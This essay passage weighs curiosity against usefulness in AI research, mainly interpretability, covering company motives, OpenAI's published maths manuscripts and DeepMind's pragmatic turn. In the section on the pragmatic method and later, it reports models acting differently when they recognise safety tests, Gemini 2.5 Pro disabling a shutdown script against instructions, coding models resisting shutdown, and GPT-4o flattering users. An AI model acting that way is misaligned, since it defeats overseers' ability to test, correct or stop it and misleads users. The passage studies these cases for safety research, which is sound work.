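A simple theorem shows how unstable these placements are. It concerns the basic training rule, θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)). Suppose the slope of the error L never changes faster than some fixed rate M, so that for any two settings of the weights, a and b,

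‖∇L(a) − ∇L(b)‖ ≤ M‖a − b‖

Then one can prove that

L(θ(t+1)) ≤ L(θ(t)) − η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L(θ(t))‖²

The amount subtracted is positive whenever η is less than 2/M and the slope is not zero, so every step below that size reduces the error. Real networks may not satisfy the assumption, but the result is a small but representative example of what theorists do. A mathematician may prove it to learn why training works at all, while an engineer may want the same proof because it gives a limit on the step size, and a well-chosen step size saves computing power.

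The other projects can move around in the same way:

| Project | Bohr's purpose | Pasteur's purpose | Edison's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping features | Learn how networks represent concepts | Learn this in order to recognise dangerous concepts | Find the feature behind one customer's complaint |
| Proving a theorem about training | Learn why training reduces error | Learn this in order to make training more reliable | Get a safe step size for the next training run |
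| Building a monitoring probe | Learn whether networks represent truth in a general way | Learn this in order to detect dishonesty | Get an alarm working before a release |

One project can have several of these purposes. A project to map a model's features belongs with Bohr if we count only a researcher's curiosity. It belongs with Pasteur if we also count a manager's desire for safer models, and it might belong with Edison if we count only an investor's hope of selling explanations to banks.

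One way to choose, following Stokes's remarks about the course of the work, is to look at who decides what happens next. Suppose the researcher finds a strange family of features with no apparent bearing on safety. If she can spend six months studying it, the project is guided by curiosity at that point. If her manager sends her back to a list of dangerous concepts, it is guided by considerations of use. The same project can switch between the two several times in a year. The investor's hopes explain why the project is funded, but they don't determine what kind of research it is. The drawback of this method is that outsiders seldom see these decisions, so they usually have to classify a lab's research from its published papers and its executives' descriptions.

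### Studying things that people made

Unlike physicists studying the atom, AI labs designed the systems they study. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, gave reasons in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) to doubt that this makes all research on models engineering. He described an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment (its materials and their organisation) and an outer environment (the surroundings in which it has to work). When an artefact suits its surroundings well, people can often predict its behaviour from its purpose alone. A navigator can rely on a good ship's clock without knowing how it works. The inner environment becomes apparent when the artefact reaches its limits, for example when rough seas throw off the clock.

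This helps to explain why a model's good behaviour in ordinary use reveals little about its insides. Simon also thought computers should be studied by experiment, even though people had designed every part of them. Designers of early time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once, had to build and watch them to learn how they would behave. Neural networks fit his argument even better, because nobody wrote their inner workings. Bernal anticipated something like this in 1938, when he expected science to face a universe increasingly created by humans, with novelty "of our own making".

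Making the thing one studies does change the research, however. An AI lab that finds a model hard to understand can train one whose parts are easier to interpret, whereas a physicist cannot simplify the atom. That may be wise, but it may also leave the original question unanswered, because findings about the simpler model may not hold for the models people use. What companies choose to build can also affect how fundamental a discovery about AI turns out to be. If most networks pack many features into each neuron, superposition is a broad fact about existing AI systems. If companies switched to a design that kept features apart, perhaps because it was cheaper to run, the same finding would describe only old models.

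## Can an AI company claim to want knowledge for its own sake?

Chris Olah of Anthropic thinks neural networks would be worth studying even if safety were a less urgent problem. A company that employs people like him might say that it wants knowledge for its own sake. This could mean that curiosity motivates its researchers, that the company itself wants to know, or that the knowledge has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end rather than as a means. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, curiosity may lead a researcher to spend years on something trivial.

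In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that people confuse two questions about value. One is whether we value a thing as an end or as a means, and the other is whether its value comes from the thing itself or depends on something else. We can value a thing as an end even when its value depends on circumstances. One of her examples is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which someone might choose partly for its own sake, but only because of the part frying pans play in people's lives. Similarly, an executive who valued understanding language models as an end, but only because so many people now depend on the models, would still want that knowledge for its own sake.

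### What moves the researchers

Olah's remark, from his essay *Interpretability Dreams*, is mainly a claim about the value of the research, and he names safety as the goal at the start of the same sentence. He also wrote of "worlds with less pressing safety concerns", which would still have some.

Another passage in the essay is better evidence of curiosity. Computers have proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, but many people find the proof ugly because no person can follow all of it. Olah admitted that some of his team reacted similarly to the idea of having AI systems do interpretability research. People who cared only about safe models would have no reason to feel this way. They might doubt whether they could trust an AI to check another AI, but Olah treats that as a separate worry. The reaction suggests that he and his colleagues want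 to understand the networks themselves. Yet he wrote that they would gladly accept automation if it proved to be the best path, so he put safety first where the two aims conflict.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, give curiosity a smaller role. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) addresses a gap in traditional models of rational action, which treat an agent as cleanly separate from its environment, whereas a real AI system is part of the world it acts on. The essay that closes the series, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), presents the problem as an intellectual puzzle but says that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for working on it. The ultimate reason is that developers would be in a bad position if they built powerful systems with confused ideas about agency.

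MIRI nevertheless recommends curiosity as a way of working. Researchers who think only about practical impact are tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach a conclusion, whereas curious ones go back and check their assumptions. Curiosity can be real even if researchers adopt it for its benefits, just as someone can take up the piano to keep her mind sharp and come to love playing it.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) made a stronger case. Workshop organisers had asked David Bau, who runs a university interpretability lab, to respond to the case for pragmatic interpretability. Bau recounted how Venetian glassmakers in 1600 were making spectacles, a very practical use of their craft. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from Venetian glass and showed the city's senators distant ships, and they doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed his telescope at the sky, which Bau said he had no practical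 reason to do. Bau thinks AI has created a similar moment, because people can now take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is.

A reader objected that Galileo was not acting out of idle curiosity, since he had long wrestled with the deepest scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited his text to explain that Galileo already found Copernicus's Sun-centered theory compelling. Galileo is still a good example of someone who wanted knowledge, because his purpose was to find out whether something was true. But his example doesn't support advising researchers to look at whatever catches their eye.

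Galileo also had other motives. In 1610 he named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici, the ruling family of Florence, and they gave him a post at court. A person can want two things from the same piece of work, so his ambition does not show that his curiosity was false, but it does cast doubt on any claim that he acted purely from curiosity. To say truthfully that only curiosity moved her, a researcher has to rule out salary, reputation, friendship with colleagues and the hope of doing good, and people are not especially good at knowing their own minds. Olah and MIRI do not claim to be moved only by curiosity, and they could not, since both name safety as the goal.

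The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that it was a mistake to look for a special scientific motive. He counted disinterestedness among the norms of science, but he meant a norm that the institution imposes on people with all sorts of motives. Scientists have to answer to other experts who can check their work, which keeps the ambitious honest as well as the curious. If Merton was right, anyone deciding whether to trust a lab's findings should worry less about its researchers' motives than about whether outsiders can check the findings.

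### Can a company be curious?

A company has no feelings, so it cannot be fascinated by a neural network as Olah is. But people often say that a company intends to do something, and some philosophers think such statements can be literally true. Peter French argued in 1979 that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of lines of authority and rules for reaching decisions. In his view, a company acts for its own reasons when an act passes through this structure and carries out an established policy. By that standard, a company could want knowledge for its own sake if it had and followed a policy of funding some research simply because the answers would be interesting.

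Christian List and Philip Pettit explained in *Group Agency* (2011) how a group's attitudes can differ from its members'. Suppose three executives vote on an interpretability project, and each considers any one good reason enough to approve it.

| | Will it make models safer? | Will it help with hiring? | Is it worth knowing for its own sake? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
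| Executive B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Executive C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The executives vote unanimously to fund the project, but a majority rejects each reason for it. If they had voted on the reasons instead, they would have turned the project down. Executive C can say that she wants the knowledge for its own sake, but she cannot say that the company does. For the company to have its own motive, the executives would need a way to settle on a reason together, such as a written case they all have to approve.

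Other philosophers think talk of a company's motives is only shorthand for the motives of the people in it. The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because both views require looking at how the people in charge make decisions.

A company's legal purpose is easy to look up, but it is limited evidence of whether the company wants knowledge for its own sake. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware, where it is incorporated, allows that benefit to be scientific, so a company could make knowledge its official purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, which makes knowledge a means. But a charter sets out what directors may or must pursue, which may differ from what they want. Many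 ordinary companies have charters that allow any lawful business, though they are interested in only a few kinds.

### Taking the other reasons away

One way to test a company's claim is to ask whether it would still fund the work if the work did nothing for safety, hiring, reputation or later profit. The inequality given earlier for a firm that cares only about profit can be extended to one that also cares about safety and knowledge. Such a firm funds a project when

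p × s × V + B + S + K > C

As before, p × s × V is the profit the firm expects from the result, B covers side benefits such as hiring and reputation, and C is the cost. S is what the firm would pay for the gain in safety, and K is what it would pay just to know the answer. The test is whether K > C when all the other benefits are set to zero.

Whether a company would fund research out of curiosity alone is a hard test, and a company can fail it even if its curiosity is real. Suppose a project costs $10m, and the executives would pay $4m for safety, $4m for hiring and reputation, $1m for the chance of profit and $2m to know the answer. The total is $11m, so they go ahead. The company fails the test, because the executives would pay only $2m out of curiosity. But without that $2m the total would be $9m, and they would turn the project down. Such a company can truthfully say that it wants the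 knowledge for its own sake, as long as it doesn't claim that it would fund the research for that reason alone.

A company can benefit from its researchers' curiosity without sharing it. Stern found that some scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to do science, so an employer with no interest in the answers may still let its staff pursue them. In that case, the researchers' curiosity counts toward B in the formula, and K remains zero.

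Nobody can remove all of a company's other reasons for doing research at once, but events sometimes remove one or two. If a line of research stops looking useful for safety but remains interesting, outsiders can watch whether the company keeps paying for it, allowing for what the same chips could earn from customers. Anonymous gifts to outside researchers would also be evidence, since they would do little for the company's reputation or hiring. Internal budget requests would be better evidence still. If managers regularly approved projects whose only stated benefit was answering an interesting question, that would be close to the policy French had in mind.

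The public evidence falls well short of showing that an AI company wants knowledge for its own sake. Amodei says Anthropic's early spending on interpretability had no commercial value at the time, but this rules out only immediate profit as a motive. The company also wanted to make AI safer, and the research could still help it hire. His account is good evidence that Anthropic would pay for research without a quick return, but it tells us almost nothing about whether curiosity was a reason.

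### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. They fall into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. This seems about as pure as company research gets, because hardly anyone could use the results in a product.

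One manuscript, for example, concerns how fast a computer can multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows each. The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications. Mathematicians had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and the manuscript lowers it to 2.25, according to Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*. The result may not make AI models faster, even though they spend most of their computing power on this kind of multiplication, because the number of steps is c × n^2.25 and c may be enormous. If c were, say, a trillion, the new method would beat the school method only when n^0.75 is more than 10¹², which would require tables with over 10¹⁶ rows, too large for any computer to store. A commentator whom Zvi quotes had not found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

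Publishing such a theorem can still be valuable to the company. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as "an unusual form of marketing" that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their smartest models. OpenAI is working towards releasing the model behind the manuscripts, and a proof that nobody can use still shows customers what the model can do. Mathematics may also help companies build better models. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies are interested partly because they see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

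OpenAI's own reasons are mixed. It says it wants to advance human knowledge, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Two weeks before the release, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had called mathematics "a fundamental science" and added that new discoveries might have many applications. These are good reasons, but the way the results came about gives little sign that OpenAI would have spent much on the knowledge alone. They came from a test in which staff gave the model about 4,000 problems, because its scores on existing mathematics benchmarks could hardly go any higher. Each result took, on average, computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, so the theorems cost little for a company that had to test its model anyway.

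The model's attempt on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1m prize, was more expensive, using millions of dollars' worth of computing power. By its own account, OpenAI started only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. This looks like rivalry, since a competitor's success does not make the problems more interesting. But the news also suggested that the problems were within reach, which would have made the attempt more attractive to a curious company too.

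In some cases it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI wanted to know the answer. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that people at the company had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed the problems itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, no human had been curious about some of this knowledge, though it could still be valuable for its own sake.

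Whether OpenAI publishes the model's failures is a better test of its interest in knowledge. The company published the number of problems it had tried, but not a list of the ones the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants it to publish that list because that is how open science works. The list would teach mathematicians something about which problems are hard but would have no marketing value, so publishing it would be some evidence that OpenAI cares about knowledge as well as publicity. The company has also promised to pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand the results. This promise is a better sign than the manuscripts themselves, but it came after a month of public anger from mathematicians and may be partly an attempt to win them back.

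By Merton's standard, the release did fairly well on the proofs and badly on the model. Anyone could read the manuscripts, and readers soon found mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results also had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But outsiders cannot run the model, so they have to trust OpenAI's account of how it found the proofs.

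### Would a pure motive justify the work?

If OpenAI had produced the manuscripts purely out of curiosity, that would be to its credit, but it would not show that the results were worth having.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They argue that solving problems is a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them. If the value lies in understanding, a correct proof has little value until people understand it. Someone who knows only that Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified a theorem still does not know why the theorem is true.

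Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept the classification of certain basic structures, the finite simple groups, though its proof runs to thousands of pages and no one person can fully take it in. Perhaps many mathematicians will have to work together to make sense of what an AI system produces. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands that one person grasp each proof. But those mathematicians would still have to do the work of understanding, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) predicts that it will take years. So it is better to describe the manuscripts as something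 people might gain valuable knowledge from than as knowledge already gained.

Philip Kitcher raises a more general difficulty in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), arguing that nobody seeks truth as such. There are endless truths about the number of grains in each handful of sand, and no one funds a search for them. Scientists look for significant truths, and which truths are significant depends on what people at a given time are curious about and need. Choosing a question therefore involves a judgement that others can criticise. Kitcher rejects what he calls the "myth of purity", the idea that pure science seeks only truth, so that moral and political criticism applies only to its uses. Wanting only to know also doesn't excuse a researcher from considering the consequences of her work, including harm she can see it is likely to cause.

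Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists share everyone's duty not to be reckless, by knowingly taking unreasonable risks with other people, or negligent, by overlooking risks that a reasonable person would have noticed. She rejects some scientists' view that their task of finding the truth exempts them, because knowledge does not always outweigh other goods. Scientists could let an outside body judge the risks for them, but they would then have to give up much of their freedom to choose their own research. She thinks most would rather keep both the freedom and the responsibility.

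Her standard concerns foreseeable effects, so the same kind of research can become riskier to publish as people learn more. James Chadwick could hardly have predicted atomic weapons when he discovered the neutron in 1932. By early 1939 physicists knew that neutrons could split uranium, and Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris may have been as curious as Chadwick, but it published despite Szilard's warning.

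OpenAI was also warned. After it approached several mathematicians about forming a board, they instead set up an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. The panel began its first statement by advising companies not to test their internal models on advanced mathematical problems, according to a critical association of mathematicians quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The panel feared a two-tier system in which the labs get ahead of everyone else. Young researchers may already have been harmed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said the release had wiped out the whole research programmes of many people early in their careers, Tom's Hardware reports in *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. He is not neutral, since he has accused OpenAI of using his ideas,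 which it denies.

OpenAI may still have been right to publish, because hiding finished proofs would have left young mathematicians working on questions that a company had already answered. But under Douglas's argument, OpenAI is responsible for that choice, and it has not passed that responsibility to anyone else. The panel, AGMAI, states that it has no power to make decisions at any company and that each company remains responsible for its own.

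### When curiosity does harm

An awkward objection to praising curiosity in AI research is that curiosity helped create the dangers that safety researchers now worry about. For decades people studied neural networks because they wanted to know how intelligence works, and Geoffrey Hinton was one of the most important of them. In 2015, according to Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention*, Hinton said that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he continued the research, he said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

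Defenders of curiosity reply that the danger arose when the field set aside early researchers' aim of understanding the mind and turned to training ever larger networks for higher scores. Competition and money have certainly driven much of the recent progress. But this history is easy to tell in hindsight, and it fits Hinton badly, since he helped found deep learning and gave discovery as his reason. Curiosity seems to have started the work, and commercial rivalry then sped it up.

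Interpretability researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale, because an explanation of how models work can help engineers build stronger ones. Most engineers improve models by trial and error. With a good theory, they can skip designs that are not worth trying, so they search faster and may arrive at a more capable model that again nobody understands. Something like this happened after Anthropic researchers described induction heads, a mechanism by which a model finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used small tasks based on that mechanism to find what a rival to the transformer lacked, and then designed a better version.

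A single example shows that interpretability research can improve capabilities, but not how much it does so overall. Developers made enormous progress for years while understanding very little about their models, which suggests that interpretability has added only modestly to capabilities so far. This becomes less reassuring as the research improves, though. If researchers ever reach the full understanding that ambitious interpretability aims for, engineers would very likely find a use for it.

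A lab can decide whether to publish a finding by comparing how much it would help safety research with how much it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. A finding that saves safety researchers a year and brings dangerous systems forward by a month is probably worth publishing. Nobody can measure these times well, but researchers can often tell which effect will be larger. A method for detecting when a model is lying mostly helps safety. An explanation of why a standard training recipe wastes half its data would be just as interesting, but every competitor would use it within weeks to train stronger models.

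Keeping the second finding secret would solve only part of the problem. The company that made the discovery could still use it to build a stronger model, and outside researchers could not check it. A lab that withholds such results for safety would also have to stop its own engineers from using them, and outsiders would find it very hard to confirm that it had.

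## How should a promise of later usefulness be judged?

AI labs seldom claim to fund research out of curiosity alone. They usually promise that the results will be useful later. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that researchers were on the right track towards his "MRI for AI". That December, a Google DeepMind team that had been pursuing a similar goal announced that it had changed direction. The argument that followed was about how researchers should choose problems, how long they should follow their curiosity, and what they should accept as progress.

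### The pragmatic method

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind team wrote that it had once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but found the field's progress towards that goal, including its own, disappointing. It now chooses problems based on how they bear on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, turns out well.

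A project starts with an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star. The goal usually concerns future models, so nobody can test it directly. The researchers therefore choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. For example, models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 can recognise safety tests and behave better during them. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. The researchers also have to check that they have removed the model's awareness of the test rather than just made it behave worse in general.

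Neel Nanda's team judges a proxy by asking whether success on it would make the researchers more confident about the North Star. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda justified this method by saying that it is very easy to fool yourself in research and that even a true finding may be useless. An objective task helps with the first problem, and a well-chosen task helps with the second.

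A proxy task can test understanding as well as control. For example, a researcher who thinks she knows why a model deceives people in some situation can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it, then try that change.

The team also wants researchers to try simple methods first. It investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that the priority of the instructions was unclear, and added a line to the prompt putting shutdown first. The model then complied every time, and the researchers had not needed to examine its internals. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the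 extra line, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

This method still allows researchers to follow their curiosity, but for a limited time. They pick a setting where they are likely to find interesting things, such as the newest models, and explore freely. The team aims for two weeks, or longer where experiments are slow. Researchers then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, the team advises them to move on, or to extend the period once at most.

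The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It would want this even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress mostly consists of shorter steps that researchers can check. It denies that it changed direction to prove its worth to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to choose its research.

### A concession about basic science

One objection to strict time limits is that they would cut off undirected exploration, which may produce the greatest discoveries. The team replied, "We think this might be true!" Its members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs, but they agree that some researchers should do it.

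They still think that, given what everyone else is doing, one more researcher would probably do more good by working pragmatically. They expect too many people to choose curiosity-driven work because many researchers enjoy it most.

This is a reasonable guess, but it depends on how many researchers are doing each kind of work. The team gives no count and admits that it can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Researchers are drawn to basic questions because they enjoy them, but employers who want results push them away from such questions, and only figures on jobs and funding could show which influence is stronger. The advice also applies only until enough people follow it, after which the next researcher should do the opposite.

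Nanda had been moving in this direction for some time. The programme notes for his July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin described the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Two such bets can have the same expected value, but it is harder to tell when the long shot is going badly, because a long shot that has produced nothing so far looks the same whether or not it was a good bet.

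### The case for following curiosity

Olah argued in 2023 that interpretability was too young for planning. Researchers had not yet agreed on its basic concepts, and he thought they first needed "a better map of the territory". He expected them to learn more by following their personal tastes, including their sense of beauty, than by working backwards from safety goals. Bau later defended curiosity in reply to Nanda.

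Olah also worried about researchers fooling themselves, but he saw a different cause. In his experience, people who start with a plausible idea of what a network is doing can easily find illusory evidence for it. Suppose a network recognises dog heads in photographs, and its earlier layers detect snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe trained on one of those layers will seem to find a dog-head detector even if the layer represents only the parts, because the parts together predict a dog head very accurately. Olah's remedy is to study small pieces of the network without a theory and build up from them.

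This is a real problem for proxy tasks. A probe for deception might respond to things that usually accompany deception, and it would score well until a model deceived people without them. But Olah's remedy has a weakness too, because researchers can spend years describing small pieces correctly and learn nothing that bears on safety.

Some supporters of ambitious interpretability reply that full understanding can be measured in its own right, and one at OpenAI suggested two tests. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can use the explanation alone to predict when the feature will be active, replace the feature's real values in the model with those predictions, and see how much worse the model performs. To test a circuit, a set of parts that supposedly produces some behaviour, they can disable everything else and see whether the behaviour remains.

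Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures this researcher could think of, so the field uses weaker ones, on which it has made progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, OpenAI trained new models to be simple, whereas the earlier team explained an existing one, so the comparison overstates the new method's advantage.

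Measures like these can show that understanding is improving, but not that it will make anyone safer, so DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious work, like everything else, by its results on practical tasks. A lab could reject that demand if it wanted understanding for its own sake, but if it funds the work as safety research, it has to explain how a smaller circuit will eventually improve safety.

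### Newton's plan for impact

The deepest objection came from a commenter whom others in the online discussion call Richard. He is almost certainly Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, because he mentions his research on "coalitional agency", the subject listed in *Richard Ngo*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He thinks that asking about impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

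Rohin Shah, whom DeepMind's team thanks for shaping its views, apparently replied that nearly all progress in the world comes from the kind of incremental work Ngo was criticising. He also said that many people think such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo had complained that engineering without a deep theory of intelligence relies on luck and can do harm as well as good, though he did not claim that everyone would die without such a theory.

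Much of this dispute is about how AI systems will fail. If each improvement in testing or monitoring removes some of the risk, researchers should accumulate them, and proxy tasks are a good way to find them. But if methods that work on today's models are likely to stop working suddenly on much stronger ones, Ngo has the better argument.

Newton and Darwin are better evidence that research doesn't need a plan for impact than that it doesn't need testing. Newton had no plan for satellites, but he could check his theory against the motions of the planets, and DeepMind's team asks for little more than that kind of check from projects that aim at understanding. The ten-year limit is harder to defend against Ngo, because Darwin took 22 years to get from his first notebook on the transmutation of species, in 1837, to the publication of *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

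DeepMind's team also provides some evidence for his side. Its main example of pragmatic success is an audit of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. But Lindsey's team works largely by picking an interesting question and trying anything that might answer it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before then, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's researchers think his team is unusually successful at exploration and that most people lack the advantages that let it work so freely. If they are right, a lab should set time limits according to who is doing the research, giving more freedom to people who have explored successfully before.

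### Traps in reading the record

Past results ought to help settle the argument, but people can easily misread them by remembering only the successes. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) encourages discouraged colleagues with a list of fields once considered obscure and irrelevant: theoretical physics before the atomic bomb, number theory before modern encryption, information theory before digital communication, and neural networks until recently. The list shows that people can be badly wrong when they dismiss a field, but not how often obscure fields become important, because it omits those that stayed obscure. Information theory is also an odd choice, since Claude Shannon developed it at a telephone company's laboratory while thinking about communication.

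Sceptics can make the same mistake. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, who had left the subject out of a 2021 list of research problems in AI safety, said after DeepMind's announcement that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He blamed the field's "genius worship culture" for interpretability's long dominance. He deserves some credit for taking his position years in advance. But most ambitious research fails, so someone who doubts all of it will usually be right, while also doubting the few programmes that work. His record on interpretability would be more informative if we could compare it with his record on everything else he doubted or backed.

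Potts has better arguments than his list. He points out that people built neural networks and can inspect every part of them, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. Some engineers would rather improve models now and leave theory for later. He replies that they should at least hope somebody else is working on the theory. That is a good reason to fund some of this research, but a lab can't use it to decide how much to fund.

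People can also credit research with results that a simpler method would have achieved. The benefit of a new technique is what it adds to what researchers could have done without it. Potts answers the complaint that interpretability has produced few major innovations partly by defining interpretability to include informal analysis of how networks behave. Under a definition that broad, almost any improvement to a model counts as a success for the field, and it is hard to imagine what would count as a failure.

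Potts is stricter about safety. In 2025, OpenAI's model GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used interpretability to detect or fix the problem. Potts wrote that August that he still had no safety success story for interpretability. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term, and also invest seriously in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

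The Sonnet 4.5 audit soon became a possible success story for the field, but the credit is hard to assign. Lindsey's team used a steering pattern derived from a single pair of prompts, and the much more elaborate sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda concluded that pursuing near-complete understanding had contributed essentially nothing. Yet his team also says that interpretability researchers have built up skill in working with a model's insides. If some of them acquired that skill while pursuing complete understanding, that programme deserves part of the credit, even though its own methods did no better than the simpler one.

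Anthropic's experiment with a planted fault raises a similar doubt, because participants could search a dataset that contained some obviously suspicious training documents. Google DeepMind admires the study but notes that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

A proxy can also stop tracking the goal. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from its goal, and to replace the proxy when it does.

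The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks that proxies will distort the whole field. He describes two measures of success, understanding a model and changing its behaviour, and predicts that the second will displace the first. Pragmatic researchers who study a model's insides have to compete with people who skip that extra work, so the projects that survive may be those that beat a benchmark and teach nobody anything. He wants researchers to commit to one aim or the other.

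His prediction is plausible, because a benchmark score is easier to report than an insight. But when the aim is safety, it is fair to make researchers compete with simpler methods, since a more difficult method doesn't make anyone safer just by being difficult. When the aim is understanding, they can compete on predictions about the model instead. Researchers need to state their aim before the results come in, because otherwise those who fail at one can always claim they were attempting the other.

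### Five years without a payoff

Supporters of a programme can also keep postponing the date by which they expect it to be useful. If they expected success within three years and the programme has produced nothing after five, they can say that such research takes a decade, and they may be right. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the date.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a research programme is productive. A productive programme has a fixed chance, h, of producing its first payoff in any given year, and an unproductive one never pays off. After n years without a payoff, the probability that the programme is productive is

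P = (1 − h)ⁿ / ((1 − h)ⁿ + 1)

Here (1 − h)ⁿ is the chance that a productive programme would have no useful results after n years. For an unproductive programme, that chance is 1. If a productive programme has a 10 per cent chance of producing a useful result each year, then after five years (1 − h)ⁿ is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and P is 0.59/1.59, or about 37 per cent. If the yearly chance is 40 per cent, (1 − h)ⁿ is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, and P falls to about 7 per cent.

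| Yearly chance of a payoff, if productive | P after 1 year | P after 5 years | P after 10 years | P after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 47% | 45% | 40% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% | 26% | 11% |
| 40% | 38% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

Two people can agree on everything that has happened and still disagree about whether to continue, because they expected results at different speeds. After five years without results, someone who expected them quickly has nearly given up, while someone who expected them slowly is only somewhat more doubtful. If the chance of a useful result were 2 per cent a year, 20 years of failure would be only weak evidence against the programme.

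Starting beliefs matter too. A supporter who began 90 per cent sure, and expected a payoff rate of 10 per cent a year, would still be 84 per cent sure after five years without a payoff. A sceptic who began at 20 per cent would have fallen to 13 per cent.

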